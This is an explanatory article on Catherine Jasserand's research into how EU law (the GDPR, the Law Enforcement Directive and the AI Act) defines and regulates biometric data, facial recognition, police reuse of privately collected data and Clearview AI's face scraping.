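# Catherine Jasserand on biometric data and facial recognition in EU law

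## Who is Catherine Jasserand, and which laws and terms does her work turn on?

Catherine Jasserand is a legal scholar who studies how European Union law treats data about people's bodies, especially their faces. She is Assistant Professor of Fundamental Rights and Technology at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. Since 2016 she has written about what counts as biometric data, when the police may reuse data that companies collected, whether a company may gather images of faces from the internet, and how far the police may use facial recognition in public places.

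She studied European law at Panthéon-Sorbonne in Paris and technology law at Berkeley, and qualified as a lawyer in France and New York, according to the University of Groningen's staff page *C.A. (Catherine) Jasserand*. From 2010 to 2013 she worked on intellectual property and media law at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), according to IViR's profile *C.A. Jasserand*. She moved to Groningen in 2014 and defended her doctoral thesis there in July 2019. The thesis, Jasserand-Breeman's *Reprocessing of biometric data for law enforcement purposes* (2019), examines what happens to people's safeguards when the police reuse such data. INGRESS, an EU project on fingerprint sensors, funded the work and kept her in contact with engineers for more than three years.

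She then held a Marie Curie fellowship, an EU grant for postdoctoral research, at KU Leuven in Belgium from 2020 to 2023. There she worked under Els Kindt, whose 2013 book on the law of biometric applications she had called the reference work in the field. Her project, DATAFACE, examined facial recognition in public spaces and its threat to privacy and data protection (University of Groningen, *Marie Skłodowska Curie Individual Fellowship awarded to Catherine Jasserand-Breeman*, 2020). She returned to Groningen as assistant professor in February 2024. The university's staff page, last updated on 31 July 2026, still lists her in that post, although IViR's undated profile describes her as an independent researcher.

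### How facial recognition works

Jasserand (2025), in *The EU regulation on the use of biometrics in law enforcement*, a lecture to a summer school on cybercrime, broke facial recognition into five steps. A device such as a CCTV camera or a drone captures an image. Software looks for faces in it. The software then improves the image quality and extracts the features of each face. From these it generates a template, a mathematical representation of the most important features. Clearview AI, an American company that runs a search engine for faces, uses templates of 512 data points each, according to a complaint by the privacy group NOYB that Jasserand quoted. In the last step, the system compares the new template with one or more it already holds. The comparison measures how alike two templates are, so a match is a matter of probability.

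Facial recognition can be used for verification or identification. Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing their face with one stored record, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. Identification compares an unknown face with stored records of many people to find out whose it is, as when detectives run a picture of a suspect through a police database. If the police use identification to find one wanted person in a busy square, the system also has to process the faces of everyone else who walks past.

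The police can run the comparison live, while people are in front of the camera, or retrospectively, on recordings. Jasserand warned that "real-time" has no technical definition, so lawyers have to draw the line between live and retrospective use. She also distinguished facial recognition from software that guesses a person's age or sex from the face and software that infers emotions from expressions. Both may use the same camera and the same kind of measurements as facial recognition, but neither tries to establish who the person is.

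### The three laws

Among the EU laws that govern facial recognition systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) cover personal data, and the AI Act covers the systems and their use.

Until 2009 the EU legislated separately for the internal market and for police cooperation, and its data protection rules were divided the same way. Jasserand's *Legal Nature of Biometric Data* (2016) recounts how the Lisbon Treaty abolished that structure and gave the EU a general power to legislate on data protection. The reform that followed still produced two separate laws in April 2016. Both give effect to Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a law may restrict that right if the restriction respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate.

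The GDPR binds companies and most public bodies, and has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018. The LED applies only when a "competent authority" processes data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. Competent authorities are the police, the criminal courts and other bodies that the state has entrusted with such tasks. A police force's payroll therefore falls under the GDPR, while its suspect database falls under the LED. National security services fall outside the LED. Because the LED is a directive, each member state had to write it into its own law by 6 May 2018, and national versions differ.

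Jasserand's thesis is about data that moves from one regime to the other. For example, the GDPR governs a supermarket's camera footage while the supermarket holds it, and the LED governs detectives' use of the same footage in a criminal investigation.

Under the LED, a police force that plans to use facial recognition in public spaces must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people affected. It must also build data protection into the system's design, for example by securing the stored templates, and follow restrictions on decisions made without human involvement.

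The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, and on deployers, who use it. A police force that uses face recognition software is a deployer, and it is also a provider if it built the software itself. The Act also binds providers established outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence, national security or scientific research purposes.

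Some practices the Act prohibits. Four of the prohibitions concern biometric systems:

- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to deduce such things as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- creating or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV;
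- real-time remote biometric identification by the police in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions that national law may authorise.

Remote biometric identification (RBI) is the Act's term for identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Facial recognition is the standard example, though the Act never regulates it by name.

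The AI Act permits high-risk systems, with conditions. This tier includes retrospective identification by the police and live identification under one of the exceptions. Providers must manage risks, document the system and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Public bodies that deploy such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, arrange for human oversight and keep logs. The police also need an authorisation for retrospective searches. The LED still applies, and Jasserand told an audience in 2025 that any use the AI Act allows must also satisfy data protection law and the Charter.

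### When the AI Act applies

The EU has since delayed part of the Act's timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law came out of a package that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise the Act were late.

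| Rules | Apply from | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, including scraping and live police identification | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Prohibitions on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Added |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including RBI | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

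The ban on live identification by police has applied since February 2025, but the duties for retrospective searches start only in December 2027. A high-risk system already in service on that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore keep using an existing search tool until then without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, provided the tool's design does not change significantly, but the LED would apply throughout.

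### "Biometrics" and "biometric data"

Jasserand published her first article on the subject in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR and the LED. *Avoiding Terminological Confusion between the Notions of 'Biometrics' and 'Biometric Data'* (2016), in the journal *International Data Privacy Law*, begins with the complaint that European bodies used "biometrics" to mean the data, the method of identification and the technology, often without noticing that they had switched meanings. The founding texts of European data protection, a Council of Europe convention of 1981 and an EU directive of 1995, contained neither "biometrics" nor "biometric data". Advisory bodies had been filling that gap since the early 2000s.

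The article, which Jasserand-Breeman reprinted as a chapter of the thesis, goes through their documents one by one. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised the Commission before the GDPR, mostly used "biometrics" to mean the data, but in a 2012 opinion it also used the word for identification methods and for technologies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, used it for data in its opinions and for methods of recognition in its online glossary. At the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, a committee defined "biometrics" as systems in 2005. The Council's parliamentary assembly adopted that definition in 2011, but the assembly's preparatory report wrongly credited it to the Supervisor's glossary.

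Engineers had also disagreed about what "biometrics" means. The word once meant the statistical study of living things, and its use for recognising people by machine dates only from the 1980s. In December 2012 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a common vocabulary, ISO/IEC 2382-37. It defines biometrics as the "automated recognition of individuals based on their biological and behavioural characteristics", which covers both identification and verification. The standard rejects the singular noun, as in "the biometric recorded in my passport is a facial image". Jasserand advised lawyers to use "biometrics" only in the ISO sense.

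Jasserand treated "biometric data" differently, concluding that its technical and legal meanings serve different purposes and cannot be merged. In the ISO vocabulary, the term covers what a system handles at every stage: the sample, such as an image of a face; the features, which are numbers or labels that software extracts from the sample; the reference, which the system stores; and the probe, which it compares with the reference. None of this needs to be attributable to a particular person, whereas data protection law applies only to information about someone who is identified or identifiable.

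Jasserand argues that lawyers should follow the engineers' definition of "biometrics" but need not follow their definition of "biometric data", because "biometrics" had no legal meaning of its own in data protection and a second sense only caused confusion, while "biometric data" was about to become a statutory category that decides which rules apply. The ISO standard is not binding, but Italy's data protection authority had already adopted its definitions in 2014.

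Suppose a company keeps ten thousand face templates and has deleted every name. An engineer who follows the ISO vocabulary can call them biometric data without asking whose they are. A lawyer has to ask whether anyone could still link a template to a person, because data protection law applies only if someone could. The company would then need a legal ground for keeping the templates, and the people concerned would have rights such as access to their data. In a 2003 document, the Working Party described biometric data as always relating to a person who is generally identifiable, but a footnote allowed that templates might not be personal data if nobody could reasonably trace them back to a person. *Legal Nature of Biometric Data* notes Kindt's objection that the Working Party offered no clear criteria for telling the cases apart. In 2012 the Working Party merely repeated that biometric data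 are personal data "in most cases".

The company's case depends on what means of tracing people exist, so clearer terms would not have decided it. But the Working Party had discussed the legal status of biometric data four years before it defined the term in 2007. Its definition described bodily traits themselves, so a fingerprint counted as biometric data even before anyone recorded it. In her article, Jasserand asked whether the legal definition should instead mention the technical process that turns a trait into a template. The GDPR's definition does refer to "specific technical processing".

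Loose use of biometric terms continued after her article. In 2020 the European Association for Biometrics, with which she later organised workshops, criticised a joint paper by the Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor for definitions that conflicted with ISO's. According to Biometric Update's *European Association for Biometrics responds to regulators paper with clarifications*, one of its objections was that the regulators described biometric data as stored in templates, when passports that follow the international standard store a sample. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses puts remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition systems under the heading "Biometrics", although only remote identification is biometrics in the sense that Jasserand defended.

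## When does a face image become biometric data, and when is it sensitive?

Under EU law, a picture of a face can be ordinary personal data, biometric data or sensitive data, depending on how someone uses it. A company may use ordinary personal data on grounds that are fairly easy to meet, including its own "legitimate interests", but Article 9 of the GDPR forbids it to process sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

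Jasserand looked for the boundaries between these categories in *Legal Nature of Biometric Data*, published in September 2016, five months after the EU adopted the GDPR. She analysed Article 4(14) of the GDPR, which defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, "which allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Its examples are facial images and fingerprint data. The LED uses the same definition.

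### From photograph to biometric data

Biometric data must first be personal data, meaning they must relate to an identified or identifiable person. Early writers on the subject, Corien Prins and Jan Grijpink, believed that nobody could turn a biometric template back into an image, and Grijpink concluded that templates were anonymous. Engineers then partly reversed the process, and by 2015 Kai Cao and Anil Jain had rebuilt fingerprint images from templates that were very close to the originals. The later legal studies that Jasserand cited no longer treated templates as anonymous.

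In "Biometric Data, Within and Beyond Data Protection", a chapter in van der Sloot and van Schendel's *The Boundaries of Data* (2024), Jasserand argued that the earliest stage of facial recognition may involve no personal data. Face detection software only sorts the objects in a picture into faces and non-faces, which may not be enough to single anyone out. Data protection authorities in Bavaria and Ireland had accepted a similar conclusion, but because the systems discarded the images at once. The Irish case concerned advertising screens. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova objected that the system chose advertisements by a viewer's age, gender or emotions and could therefore single people out. Jasserand, too, wondered whether such a system did more than detect faces.

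The GDPR does not explain what "specific technical processing" means. It must at least include capturing the face with a device, since a face is not itself data. Under Recital 51, in the GDPR's preamble, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means "allowing the unique identification or authentication" of a person. A template made from a picture in an album is therefore biometric data, but the picture itself is not.

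Els Kindt, Jasserand's former supervisor, called this distinction artificial, because every facial recognition system starts from a photograph. Jasserand agreed and added that the photograph may disclose more about a person than the template does. She also found no clear moment at which a photograph becomes biometric data. It could be when software extracts the features, or as soon as the image is good enough for software to do so. EU law already uses the second test for the Schengen Information System, a database shared by police and border guards. Its rules define facial images as images with high enough resolution and quality for automated matching.

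### Must the person be identified?

In her most ambitious claim of 2016, Jasserand argued that the words "unique identification" require biometric data to relate to a person who is already identified. In data protection law, that means singled out from others, even without a name. Ordinary personal data need only relate to an identifiable person, someone whom others could single out by means they are reasonably likely to use. She drew on Waltraut Kotschy, who had described unique identification as the highest degree of identification in a commentary on the GDPR's predecessor.

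On this account, whether data are legally biometric depends on the outcome of the comparison. If a camera at an office door matches a visitor's face to a stored template, the visitor is identified and the data are biometric. If it finds no match, the visitor remains unidentified, and *Legal Nature of Biometric Data* does not treat the data as legally biometric, though they may still be personal because another organisation might be able to match them.

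That is hard to defend, because if the police scan a crowd for one suspect, the suspect's data would get stronger protection than the data of thousands of uninvolved people. Article 4(14) also counts against it, since a template "allows" identification before anyone runs a search. Britain's data protection authority said in 2021 that data processed to identify someone uniquely are sensitive whether or not the system finds a match.

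Jasserand reported that position in her 2024 chapter, but her own had softened by then. She still tied the phrase to an identified person, but now meant someone the system singles out by bodily characteristics. She also suggested that the definition describes the whole process leading up to a comparison, a reading that protects people in the crowd as well as the suspect.

She also objected to the word "unique". Nobody has shown that everyone's fingerprints are different, and forensic scientists prefer to call such traits distinctive. She also points out that matches are only probable, a point that appears in PANELFIT's guidelines *Biometric data*, which cite her 2016 paper on the definition. If "unique identification" were read strictly, nothing would therefore fall into the category. In 2024 Jasserand proposed deleting the phrase and adopting the border-control test of image quality. This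 would make the definition easier to apply, but it would also turn a great many ordinary photographs into biometric data, because modern phones take pictures that are good enough to match.

### Does checking a claimed identity count?

Jasserand read "allow" in the legal definition of biometric data as identification (searching many records) and "confirm" as verification (checking against one), though neither word is a technical term. The Commission's original 2012 proposal had only "allow", and she welcomed the addition of "confirm". If she is right, a phone that checks its owner's face processes sensitive data just as a police search does.

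Recital 51 suggests the opposite reading. It refers to "unique identification *or* authentication", and regulators often use "authentication" to mean verification. In that case, "unique identification" seems to mean only the one-to-many search. Article 9 restricts processing "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person and does not mention authentication, so it would not cover verification.

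Jasserand answered that this would make nonsense of Article 4(14), under which data can *confirm* a unique identification. A recital helps to interpret an article but is not binding, so her textual argument is stronger, but the drafting history favours her opponents. The negotiators added the condition about purpose late, apparently to match a draft revision of the Council of Europe's data protection convention, and the biometrics industry had asked the convention's drafters to leave verification out of the sensitive category. In 2024 she conceded that verification's status was "less clear" than identification's.

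Other scholars disagree about whether Article 9 covers verification. The 2024 chapter *AI Act's ripple effect on biometric data*, by Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues, lists Kindt and a commentary by Christopher Kuner and others among those who think it does not. Jasserand and Kindt, who disagree on this point, are both among the chapter's six authors. The chapter also reports that regulators have agreed with Jasserand. In 2023 guidelines on police use of facial recognition, the European Data Protection Board, the successor to the Article 29 Working Party, treated both verification and identification as processing sensitive data. Spain's data protection authority then did the same under the GDPR.

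The European Commission has since proposed an exception for some verification, which the Digital Omnibus would add to Article 9 as point (l). *Changes to GDPR Article 9* (Tsuiman, 2025), a letter from the identity-checking company Veriff to Estonia's justice ministry, reproduces the text. The exception would permit verification where the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are "under the sole control of the data subject". This would cover a phone that keeps its owner's template on the device, but not an employer who stores the templates of all staff on a central server and controls the means of checking them.

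This proposal supports Jasserand's reading, because verification needs an exception only if the prohibition covers it. The proposal would not change the definition of biometric data. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed the idea but wanted the recital to say that organisations should use less intrusive methods where reasonable. The industry association Eurosmart (2026) wants the exception to cover identification too, provided that no single entity can control or read the stored data in clear during the search.

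None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, on which the definition of biometric data rests. Negotiations with the Parliament come next, and Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned on 17 November.

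### Sensitive by use

Most kinds of sensitive data, such as health or genetic data, are sensitive however they are used, but biometric data are sensitive only when someone processes them to identify a person uniquely. The European Parliament had voted in 2014 to add biometric data to the list of sensitive data without that condition.

*Legal Nature of Biometric Data* questions whether the condition was wise. Studies had linked fingerprint patterns to diabetes risk and to ancestry. The legal scholar Yue Liu argued that biometric data deserve protection in themselves because they give access to all kinds of other information about a person. Advocate General Mengozzi, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, also called biometric data sensitive by nature in a 2013 case about fingerprints in passports, though the Court did not follow him on that point. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights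 had held that fingerprints contain less information than DNA. Jasserand thought that court should reconsider in light of newer science, but she admitted that nobody had established whether a template, as opposed to an image, reveals ancestry or illness.

A purpose test also leaves stored data less protected. Jasserand and Kindt both doubt that merely keeping templates amounts to "uniquely identifying" anyone. Sumer and colleagues warn that a company can collect face images for one purpose and store them centrally under the easier rules, and that the images can later be used for another purpose, for example by the police. The gap is probably narrower for templates than for photographs, because Article 9 depends on the purpose of processing, and a company that stores templates to search them later already has identification as its purpose. Staff portraits kept in a folder are not being processed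 for that purpose until someone decides to run recognition software on them.

The EU Court of Justice partly closed the gap in August 2022, when it held in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal something such as a person's sexual orientation. In *Mapping the EU biometric data landscape*, an earlier version of the 2024 chapter, Sumer, Menendez and colleagues cite the ruling to support the view that an untransformed face image can be sensitive when its use discloses ethnicity or health. The case did not involve photographs, and most photographs of faces give some hint of ethnicity, so the courts will have to decide how far the principle goes.

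For the police, Article 10 LED takes the place of Article 9 GDPR. Jasserand, who has written a commentary chapter on it, summarised its conditions in her 2025 lecture. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the police must apply appropriate safeguards. They also need one of three grounds:

- EU or national law authorises the processing, in terms that are clear, precise and foreseeable in their application;
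- it protects someone's vital interests;
- the person concerned has manifestly made the data public.

Consent is not one of the grounds. Even when a suspect has posted a picture publicly, the police must still show strict necessity.

The LED has no counterpart to Recital 51, and Jasserand has taken different positions on whether photographs are biometric data under it. In their 2024 chapter, Jasserand and Sumer argue that photographs might count as biometric data even before anyone transforms them, partly because automated police systems, such as those for fingerprints, process images rather than templates. In a 2025 talk, she said that "mere" photographs are not biometric data under the LED, including pictures that the police take from social media for a later search. The second view aligns the LED with the GDPR. It also means that Article 10 does not apply when the police collect pictures,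 only once they prepare them for recognition, unless the pictures are sensitive for some other reason.

### The AI Act's wider definition

Article 3(34) of the AI Act repeats the GDPR's definition of biometric data but omits the words about unique identification. The Commission's 2021 proposal had copied that definition in full. In 2022 the Council proposed deleting the phrase. The Parliament preferred to keep the GDPR's term and add a second one, "biometrics-based data", for signals such as facial expressions, pulse or keystrokes that may or may not identify anyone. The final text follows the Council's proposal.

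The deletion matters because the Act defines emotion recognition systems and biometric categorisation systems, which sort people into groups, by their use of biometric data. Neither kind of system needs to identify anyone. Under the GDPR's definition, software that detects happiness by measuring the corners of a mouth might not process biometric data, and the Act's rules on emotion recognition would then not apply to it.

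Recital 14 makes this less clear by saying that "biometric data" in the Act should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition. Taken literally, that could bring back the requirement of unique identification. But the recital also says that biometric data can be used to categorise people and recognise their emotions, so the legislators evidently meant to include both uses. The sensible reading is that the GDPR guides the interpretation of the words the two definitions share, such as "specific technical processing".

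The shared requirement that biometric data be personal data limits the AI Act. The Parliament's term, "biometrics-based data", did not include that requirement. If the Irish authority was right about the advertising screens, a billboard that detects the moods of passers-by and immediately discards each image would handle no personal data, so it would not count as an emotion recognition system. Purtova's objection therefore applies to the AI Act as much as to the GDPR.

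Sumer and colleagues call the new definition more logical and more protective of fundamental rights, but they expect confusion when lawyers read it beside the GDPR's. They want a dedicated law with one harmonised definition. In a solo chapter written before the Act was final, Jasserand criticised the EU institutions for trying to "circumvent" the GDPR's definition by creating new sub-categories, and urged them to fix the original. Dropping "unique identification" from the GDPR as well would fix it and align the two texts, but the Commission's proposal for a verification exception leaves the phrase in place.

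### Emotions and categories: what the Act bans

Article 5(1)(f) bans selling or using a system to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban by citing doubts about the science and the imbalance of power between, for example, an employer and an employee. Pain and fatigue count as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep. The Act also does not treat software as emotion recognition if it only detects an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile, without inferring a feeling from it.

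The biometric categorisation banned by Article 5(1)(g) includes deducing a person's race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Jasserand's two examples are inferring someone's politics from a picture of their face and their sexual orientation from their voice. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the police may sort images by hair or eye colour. The definition of categorisation also excludes features that are a minor part of another commercial service, such as face filters on social media.

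Emotion recognition outside work and education is high-risk, and so is categorisation by other sensitive or protected attributes. The Parliament had wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing and border control too, but the final Act classed these uses as high-risk. The stated reasons for the workplace ban, weak science and unequal power, do not explain that choice, because the science is no better in policing and a suspect has less power against a detective than an employee has against a manager.

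The bans took effect six months before the Act's provisions on non-compliance. Jasserand noted that, according to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, national courts can enforce the bans themselves.

On emotion recognition and categorisation, Jasserand's lecture mostly set out the law. She was more critical of polygraphs, or lie detectors, which she said rest on the presumption that lies can be detected at all. The Act lists polygraphs as high-risk when police, migration or asylum authorities use them. They do not appear under its "Biometrics" heading, though Jasserand placed them between emotion recognition and predictive policing.

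She argued that the Act cannot make a polygraph scientifically valid or determine which studies could show that its results are reliable. It also does not give the police a legal basis for using one. The high-risk listing applies only where EU or national law already permits the tool, and some member states prohibit it. Even where national law permits its use, the police would have to respect privacy, the presumption of innocence and the right not to incriminate oneself.

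Her argument exposes a weakness in the high-risk tier. A manufacturer can document its software, test it for errors and arrange human oversight without showing that a trembling voice means a lie. If the test data came from volunteers told to lie, a high accuracy score would measure how well the software worked on them, and a court might learn very little from it about a frightened asylum seeker.

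### One photograph under three laws

Suppose Marta posts a holiday photograph of herself, under her own name, on a photo-sharing site. The site makes a template of her face to find her in other users' pictures. A second program estimates her mood from the same photograph to choose which advertisements she sees. The LED column shows what would apply if the police took the same step in a criminal investigation.

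| Step | GDPR | LED | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta uploads the photograph | Personal data, not biometric | Personal data; Jasserand says not biometric, Sumer and colleagues leave it open | Not biometric data, because no technical processing has taken place |
| Software finds and aligns her face | Personal data, probably not yet biometric | As under the GDPR | Arguably biometric data, because no identifying purpose is needed |
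| Software makes a template to recognise her | Biometric and sensitive | Biometric and sensitive; Article 10 applies | Biometric data |
| Software searches for her in other pictures | Sensitive, match or no match; an Article 9 exception is needed | Sensitive; strict necessity, safeguards and a legal ground are needed | High-risk if the search counts as remote biometric identification |
| Software scores her mood | Personal data; sensitive if it reveals, for example, her health | As under the GDPR | High-risk emotion recognition; banned at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

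The site would probably need Marta's explicit consent for the template. It might not need consent under Article 9 for the mood score, because the program isn't used to identify her, even though the AI Act classes the program as high-risk. Jasserand's proposal to delete "unique identification" from Article 4(14) would make the measurements behind the score biometric data under the GDPR too. Being biometric data would not make them sensitive, though, unless the EU also removed Article 9's condition that the data be processed to uniquely identify someone.

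## May companies scrape faces, and may police reuse privately collected data?

In her doctoral thesis, Jasserand-Breeman concluded that people lack adequate safeguards when the police obtain biometric data that a company collected. Neither the GDPR nor the LED makes clear how the company's original purpose limits what the police may do with the data.

Jasserand began with companies that use biometrics to control access, then turned to the photographs and voice recordings that people post on social media. In 2012, Facebook users uploaded more than 300 million photographs a day. Large technology companies reported growing numbers of police requests, but did not disclose what kinds of content the police had asked for.

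### A bank's voice records

Suppose a bank records its customers' calls and keeps a voice template for each customer to check who is calling. Detectives have a recording of a blackmailer and ask the bank for the records of one customer they suspect.

Under the principle of purpose limitation in both laws, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and the safeguards in place. The detectives' request would probably fail this test because telephone banking has nothing to do with a blackmail inquiry, customers would not expect their data to be reused this way, and the reuse could lead to a prosecution. But national law can override the test for aims such as fighting crime, so the bank may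 hand over the records if criminal procedure obliges it to.

The LED has no compatibility test. Under Article 4(2), the police may process data for a purpose "other than that for which the personal data are collected" if the law authorises it and the processing is necessary and proportionate to the new purpose. The detectives do not have to consider why the bank made the template. Jasserand-Breeman called this a derogation from purpose limitation, and contrasted it with a 2013 opinion in which the Article 29 Working Party applied a compatibility test even to police uses. She wanted the EU Court of Justice to consider the original purpose when it judges proportionality.

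It is also unclear whether Article 4(2) covers the bank's data. The phrase "other than that for which" could refer to any earlier purpose, or only to an earlier police purpose, such as a different investigation. Jasserand considers both readings in one of her two 2018 articles, subtitled "The Forgotten Principle of Purpose Limitation?". On the narrow reading, the detectives' request might count as a new collection of data, and the bank's purpose would then be irrelevant. She expected member states to differ in how they interpret the rule.

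This matters more for the recorded calls than for the voice template. Article 10 LED requires strict necessity for the template on either reading, but the calls are ordinary personal data until someone processes them to recognise the speaker.

The legislators had considered specific rules on police access. The civil liberties group Statewatch leaked a draft of the directive before the official proposal of 2012. The draft required a written request, reasonable grounds and safeguards that could include a judge's approval. The Commission dropped the article from its proposal. The Parliament tried to restore rules on access, but the final directive has none. The Commission had argued that processing data across the two laws "would create problems".

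### Missing safeguards and later rulings

Her other 2018 article compares the LED with two rulings, *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) and *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), on laws that made telecoms companies keep communications records for the police. The Court required objective criteria for access, prior review by a court or independent body, and notice to the people affected once notifying them could no longer harm the investigation. Jasserand-Breeman found that the LED guarantees none of these. Unless national law adds these safeguards, detectives could obtain the customer's template without a judge's approval, and an innocent customer might never find out.

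She acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because the telecoms companies had a legal duty to keep the data and the bank does not. One suspect's template is also a much smaller intrusion than a whole population's phone records. In the thesis she suggested that prior review might be needed only where the consequences are serious, for example when the police gather intelligence without an offence or a suspect.

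Paul De Hert and Juraj Sajfert had disputed the gap in notification, arguing in 2018 that Article 13 LED already includes a duty to notify. Jasserand replied that they had not explained why, and that the article neither mentions notification expressly nor fixes a time for it. In a later paper, De Hert and Sajfert (2021) set out to correct "myths" about the LED that they attributed to other academics, including some about purpose limitation. *The principle of purpose limitation in data-driven policing* is closer to Jasserand's view. It treats the principle as the limit on reuse, but finds an "inherent tension" between it and policing that combines data from many sources.

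None of Jasserand's remedies was both quick and binding. She thought it impractical to revise a directive that the EU had only just adopted, and new telecoms privacy rules would not help a bank's customers. The European Data Protection Board could issue guidance, but it would not be binding. A national court could refer a question to the EU Court of Justice. This would give the most certainty but might require "another Schrems", a campaigner as persistent as the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems.

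She also proposed procedures that police forces could adopt themselves. The police should identify their legal basis, confine a request to a specific person and investigation, avoid linking the data to other cases, set a deletion date and inform the person afterwards. In the bank case, these limits would rule out comparing the blackmailer's voice with every customer's.

Two later rulings of the Court have partly answered her questions. 5 Essex's *The Data Brief* describes the first, a Bulgarian case. The authorities recorded a man as a victim after an incident in a bar and later charged him. He sued over the length of the proceedings, and the prosecutors wanted to use his file in their defence. The Court held in December 2022 that prosecuting someone is a different purpose from investigating the offence, so the conditions in Article 4(2) apply even within one case. The GDPR governed the use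 of the file in the civil suit. But the authorities had collected the data themselves, so the ruling does not settle what happens to a bank's records.

The second ruling, *Landeck* (October 2024), concerned Austrian police who tried to unlock a man's phone without a court's permission and without telling him. The Court interpreted the LED in light of the Charter and required all three safeguards: a law that defines the relevant offences, prior review except in urgent cases, and notice once it would no longer endanger the investigation. The ruling largely vindicates Jasserand's method, and it answered a question from a national court, the route she had recommended. But a phone reveals far more than a voice template, so courts might not require prior review for every police request to a bank for one.

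### Clearview AI's database

The bank's customers could at least know why it collected their records, whereas Clearview AI collected photographs without telling the people in them. The *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, and by October 2021 its founder claimed it had more than 10 billion images.

Jasserand (2021), in *Facial Recognition in the Wild*, a seminar talk, described the system from the complaint that NOYB, the group Schrems founded, had filed in Austria:

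1. An automated scraper searches the internet for images that contain faces and copies them, along with information such as the page's address and title.
2. Software converts every face in each image into a 512-number template, or vector.
3. The company hashes the vectors, which means converting them into shorter codes, and indexes them for searching.
4. A customer uploads a picture of a face. The system processes it in the same way and compares the result with the stored hashes.

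The search looks for similar hashes and returns the matching photographs with links to their source pages, according to CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee no. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022* (2022), the French data protection authority's decision against the company. A customer who starts with an unknown face may therefore learn the person's name, employer and circle of friends.

### Does the GDPR reach an American company?

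Clearview has no office in the EU, but the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Jasserand relied mainly on the monitoring criterion, following Hamburg's data protection authority. The authority had reasoned that Clearview records people's posts and accounts, archives their pictures over time and uses a face to link them into a profile.

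In two 2022 blog posts, Jasserand added the Italian authority's evidence that Clearview had planned to serve the EU market. Biometric Update's *Researcher explores Clearview facial recognition, GDPR allegations and enforcement* summarises the posts and mentions that Clearview had trial accounts in Europe and had deleted a reference to the GDPR from its privacy policy.

Clearview says it has no premises or customers in the EU and does nothing that would bring it under the GDPR. A similar defence worked for a time in Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after Brexit. The British data protection authority fined the company £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal quashed the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement and security agencies.

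The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025, according to *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* by Privacy International, a campaign group that had intervened in the case. The tribunal held that the UK GDPR applies to Clearview and that "behavioural monitoring" is a broad term that includes automated monitoring. The ruling supports Jasserand's argument, but it does not bind EU courts, and the Upper Tribunal sent the rest of the appeal back to the lower tribunal.

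### Did Clearview have a legal ground?

According to Jasserand, Clearview needs a legal ground to collect a photograph and an Article 9 exception to create a biometric template from it, because the template is sensitive data.

Clearview did not ask for consent. An earlier version of its privacy policy relied on "legitimate interests", a ground that requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. Jasserand objected that Clearview's interest was purely commercial, that some of the data were sensitive, and that people who post photographs do not expect a company to put them in a police search engine. Her first objection is now weaker, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that a commercial interest can be legitimate. The other two are enough to tip the balance against Clearview.

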